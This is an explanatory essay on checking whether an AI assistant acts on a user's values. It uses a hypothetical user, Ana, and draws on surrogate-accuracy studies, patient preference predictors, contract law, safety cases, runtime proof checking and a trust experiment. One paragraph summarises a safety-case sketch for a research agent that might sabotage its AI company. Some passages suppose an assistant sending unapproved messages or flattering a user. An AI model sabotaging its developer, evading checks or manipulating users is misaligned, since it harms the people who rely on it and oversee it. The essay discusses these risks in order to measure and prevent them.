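Doctors and relatives often have to work out what a patient would want when they can't ask. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose cardiac arrest left her in a persistent vegetative state. Six months later, her doctors asked her family whether to go on feeding her by tube. She had left no written instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

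In many countries, the person who decides for such a patient, called a surrogate, must follow the standard of substituted judgment. The surrogate should choose what the patient would choose if she could, even if the surrogate thinks something else would be better for her. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a counterfactual question (what would the patient decide in her present circumstances?) and a normative claim (the surrogate ought to decide the same way). Ana's assistant faces a similar question when the hospital writes during her flight. Researchers have spent decades measuring how well relatives answer the counterfactual question.

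### How well relatives know

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which researchers asked patients which treatments they would want in situations such as a coma with little chance of recovery. The researchers separately asked each patient's surrogate to predict the answers. Across 151 situations and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help either.

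Later results are similar. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71% in studies that included dementia or other cognitive impairment, with a range of 33% to 100%. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, asked 667 Swiss people aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes. Between 35% and 81% answered correctly, depending on the question, but more than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Ana's sister could also be wrong while feeling confident that she is right.

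The evidence on whether discussing a patient's wishes makes surrogates more accurate is less clear than the 2006 review suggests. Some studies in Clayton and colleagues' review found that it did, while others found no difference. Sampaio Martins, Sousa and colleagues (2022), in *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, ran a randomised trial with 58 pairs of patients and caregivers. A doctor discussed the patient's written wishes with half the pairs. A month later, agreement had improved on 8 of 12 questions in that group and on 3 of 12 in the other, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

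In a study of only 14 pairs from Clayton and colleagues' review, some surrogates watched a video of a patient with advanced dementia. All of these surrogates predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. Perhaps some surrogates know the patient well but picture the illness wrongly.

Other surrogates may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

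### Agreement that a stranger could match

A high rate of agreement doesn't necessarily show that a surrogate knows the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios*, a 2013 study, asked 200 pairs of patients and surrogates about a clot-dissolving drug. In 96% of pairs, the surrogate correctly predicted whether the patient would want it. But 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for every patient would have been more accurate than the surrogates were.

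Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The surrogates also predicted "yes" for 97.5% of patients. Randomly paired patients and surrogates would therefore have agreed 95.1% of the time (0.975 × 0.975 for yes plus 0.025 × 0.025 for no). Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, is (0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18. For another question, about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

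In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler tested a rule that ignores the individual. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases, which were probably easier than those in the full review.

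According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, this work led Annette Rid and David Wendler to formally propose a "patient preference predictor" in 2014. The predictor would use surveys to estimate what people of a patient's age, religion, education and so on usually want. Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, a language model trained further on the patient's own emails, health records and answers to questionnaires. This version might predict that S would want to continue the feeding even if most women like her would not.

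Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built the first working predictor of this general kind, using data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants. They trained one model on demographic data, one on data that a hospital would probably have, and one on richer information about each person's preferences. The models predicted whether people would want resuscitation with up to 70.6% accuracy, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. But 63.3% of Meier and colleagues' sample, which came from the same Swiss survey, wanted resuscitation. Predicting "yes" for everyone would be right about 63% of the time, so information about the individual seems to have added only about seven percentage points.

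*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found an even smaller benefit from giving a language model detailed records of survey participants. The model reached 89.0% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers, while a baseline that predicted the average answer for everyone reached 92.6%.

Suppose 95% of users would like a reminder of their brother's birthday. A program that predicts this for everyone is 95% accurate, but it is wrong about every user who doesn't want the reminder. The company would do better to report how often its program is right when a person's answer differs from most people's.

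Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that they have not yet finished or formally tested their prototype. They also acknowledge that nobody can fully validate a prediction of what a patient would want, because the patient can't confirm it at the time and, if she recovers, her illness may have changed her views. They suggest testing predictors on people who can still answer, including some who are close to losing that ability. Ana's company has an easier task because she can comment when her plane lands, although by then she may know how things turned out.

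### Whether a correct prediction is respect

The assistant might predict that Ana wouldn't want to contact her brother, because most women of her age with estranged brothers wouldn't. The prediction may be right, but it isn't based on her own reasons. Critics of the original predictor, including the philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin, argue that respecting a patient's autonomy requires more than accuracy. The personalised version partly meets this objection because it relies on what the patient herself wrote and did.

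The critics also object that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that people don't require this of relatives. If a patient told her husband last week what she wanted, he can report it without understanding why. This is a good reply about understanding, but the husband reports a wish she expressed, while the program has to infer one. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites an ethics committee's warning that digital traces and recorded conversations don't automatically count as an expressed wish. It also argues that inferred preferences must never replace a patient's own account when she can give one.

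People may also care how others predict their preferences. Ana might be content for the assistant to use her answers to a questionnaire but appalled if it analysed old letters to her brother. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a predictor and which data it may use. They take no position on what to do when nobody has asked the person. The company also can't assume that Ana would rather leave the decision to her family. Earp and colleagues cite a study in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

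Earp and colleagues discuss one suggestion that avoids much of the problem. While a person can still decide, the predictor drafts her instructions for future emergencies, and she corrects them. Before her flight, Ana could read such a draft and change "reply to the hospital" to "forward anything urgent about my brother to my sister". If the hospital then wrote, the assistant would follow her instruction instead of guessing.

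### Contracts that depend on satisfaction

Courts have also had to decide whether someone met another person's subjective standard. A painter might agree, for instance, that a client need not pay for a portrait unless she likes it. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), the California Supreme Court divided such satisfaction clauses into two kinds. If the clause concerns commercial value or whether a machine works, the test is whether a reasonable person would be satisfied. If it concerns taste or personal judgment, the party's dissatisfaction only has to be honest.

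Section 228 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, states a preference for the reasonable-person test when it is practicable. Page reports in *The Law Of Contracts* that courts also tend to prefer this test, except in matters of personal taste.

In *Mattei*, a buyer agreed to purchase land for a shopping centre if he was satisfied with the leases for the shops. The seller argued that this committed the buyer to nothing, since he could always say he was dissatisfied. The court disagreed because the buyer had to judge the leases in good faith.

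If Ana's contract promised her satisfaction, a calendar that dropped time zones would probably fail the reasonable-person test. A letter to her brother is more like the portrait, so she could reject one that most people would find kind. But if she messaged her sister that the letter was perfect and then, to avoid paying, claimed to hate it, the company could use the message against her. The law therefore treats her satisfaction as a fact that other people can investigate. Satisfaction is a weaker standard than respect, though, because flattery can make her honestly satisfied with an assistant that violates her values.

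### An assurance argument for Ana's assistant

Engineers often combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance argument, usually called a safety case in fields such as nuclear power and railways. They start with a main claim about the system and divide it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence or a stated assumption. They also look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. A defeater may contradict a claim, discredit the evidence for it, or show that the claim could be false even though the evidence is sound.

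In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute sketched an argument of this kind for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. They proposed training the agent through debates in which AI systems point out flaws in one another's answers. Their argument has four main claims: the agent has become good at debating, agents that are good at debating are mostly honest, this agent will stay about as honest once deployed, and its work can tolerate some errors. They also described the research needed to support these claims.

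For Ana, the main claim might be:

*From 1 July to 30 September, version 12 of the assistant will send Ana's brother nothing that she has not knowingly approved. We also have at least 90% confidence that it will violate her values in fewer than 0.2% of its other decisions.*

The company could support it like this, with invented evidence:

| Step | Basis | Evidence | Expires | The company withdraws it if |
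|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The software sends nothing to an address on list B unless Ana's approval of the same text is on record | Proved | A machine-checked theorem about the mail filter | 30 September | The filter changes, or the assistant gains another way to send messages |
| 2. List B contains every address and number her brother uses | Assumed | Ana has looked through the list | 31 July, then monthly | He writes from a new address |
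| 3. Ana wants the assistant to hold these messages for her approval | Endorsed | She confirmed the rule after considering examples, including the hospital's letter | 30 September | She asks to change the rule |
| 4. She understands the messages that she approves | Assumed | The screen shows her the full text and the recipient | 30 September | She says that she misread one |
| 5. She would mark fewer than 0.1% of its other decisions as violations | Measured | She marked none in a random sample of 3,000 from May and June | 30 September | The company changes the model, or she marks three violations in the weekly samples |
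| 6. She notices at least half of all violations | Measured | With her consent, the company planted 40 violations, and she caught 29 | 30 September | She catches fewer than half in a later test |
| 7. Her decisions this summer will be like those in May and June | Assumed | Her calendar shows no major changes | 30 September | She changes jobs, or a new kind of decision appears |

The first four steps support the claim about her brother, and the last three support the claim about everything else. Because Ana may miss up to half of the violations, the limit is 0.2% instead of 0.1%. Steps 5 and 6 each use a method that gives a false bound at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one bound is false is at most 10%, and the second claim has 90% confidence. At 200 decisions a day, the 0.2% limit still allows up to about 37 violations over the summer.

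The weekly samples check whether the assistant has become worse. Suppose Ana reviews 50 random decisions a week, or 650 in 13 weeks. If she would mark 0.1% of all decisions as violations, she has only about a 3% chance of finding three or more in her samples, so it is reasonable to withdraw the claim if she finds three. But if that rate rose to 0.3%, her chance of finding three or more would be only about 31%. The company should tell her that the samples can easily miss a moderate decline.

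The argument also helps people find gaps. Suppose Ana's brother can still see the family's shared calendar. The assistant adds a memorial for their mother, and the calendar automatically notifies him. The theorem about the mail filter still holds, but her brother has received a notification she didn't approve. The company could extend the filter to the shared calendar and prove the theorem for the new version, or limit its claim to mail.

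Ana's endorsement needs an expiry date because she may change her mind. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review that found most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably. That figure doesn't show how often people change their minds about their relatives, so the three-month expiry is a judgment call, and Ana should be able to change it. When her endorsement expires, the company should withdraw the certificate but leave the filter on, because an unwanted delay is usually easier to fix than an unwanted letter.

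### Proof checking while the system runs

The argument could become false between reviews. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, proposes that communicating copies of Lean check a system's conditions while it runs. In this scheme, each part of the system has a condition it must always satisfy, a rule for how it may change, and a vote on proposed changes. A "clock" connects several parts and advances only if they all agree and certain joint conditions hold. A clock can be part of a larger clock.

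For example, the mail program might vote to send a letter because the address is correct, and the approval record might vote to send it because Ana has approved a letter. The clock that connects them checks that both votes concern the same text. If the assistant changed a sentence after Ana approved the letter, the clock would stop it even though both parts had voted yes.

Gopinath proves that if every part follows its own rules and the clocks meet certain conditions, the whole system satisfies its specification. Lean has checked the proof. The specification has an upper and a lower bound:

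L_min ⊆ L_system ⊆ L_max

L_system is the set of things the system can do, L_max is what it is allowed to do, and L_min is what it must be able to do. For Ana, L_min could include sending a letter she has approved, which rules out an assistant that never does anything. This only requires that the assistant be able to send the letter, so guaranteeing that it goes out on time needs a further proof.

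The bounds can change with Ana's values, but Gopinath insists that "a revised bound cannot make an earlier violation disappear". If Ana dropped her objection to arms shares in August, buying them in July would still have been a violation.

The network of Lean checkers is still a proposal. Its guarantees, like those of any proof, would depend on how well the model matches the real software and its effects, and people would still have to choose the bounds. Runtime checking could therefore keep the first step of Ana's argument up to date, but the company couldn't use it to find out whether she still wants the rule.

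### What existing schemes certify

Existing certification schemes include IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE that describes how to address ethical concerns while designing a system. Engineers consult the people the system may affect, identify their values, and turn these into requirements that they can trace through the design. Following this process is evidence that a company took values seriously, but it doesn't show that the finished assistant acts on Ana's values.

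IEEE's CertifAIEd programme assesses AI products themselves, so it is closer to a certificate for the assistant. Its criteria cover transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. A good privacy assessment might reassure Ana about how the company stores her approvals. But the criteria don't depend on her own values, so an assistant could meet them and still buy arms shares for her.

### Whether a proof changes anyone's trust

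Even a sound certificate may not affect whether people trust a system. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much to let an adviser invest. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four advisers: an AI presented without information about its quality, an AI whose processes a well-known testing agency had supposedly certified, an AI with a supposed mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human.

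The researchers explain that such a proof could show that an AI recommends low-risk investments to every risk-averse user:

for every x: if RiskAverse(x), then LowRisk(f(x))

Here x is what the user tells the AI, and f(x) is what the AI recommends. Ana could tell a verified adviser that she dislikes risk and still receive a low-risk fund full of arms shares.

The proof made no significant difference to people's trust or to how much they invested:

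| Adviser | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a proof | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The median investment was €15,000 higher for the AI with a proof than for the other two, which Tausch and colleagues see as a possible sign of an effect on behaviour. But investments varied widely within each group, and a rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, found no significant difference either. The proof did make people feel they understood the adviser better. Their average score was 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 when they had no information. The study didn't test whether they actually understood it better.

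The money was imaginary, and the researchers explained formal verification only briefly, so the result might differ for people investing their own savings. The study also showed everyone the same portfolio, which included cryptocurrencies, so a cautious participant had some reason to doubt the supposed proof that the adviser took her preferences into account.

The outcome of the investment mattered much more. The researchers told half the participants that it had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those told of a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.42 for those told of a loss. This gap appeared even though the researchers had named market conditions as one of the causes. Ana might drop an assistant with a sound certificate after a bad year for her arms-free fund, or keep one that made her money by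 ignoring her objection.
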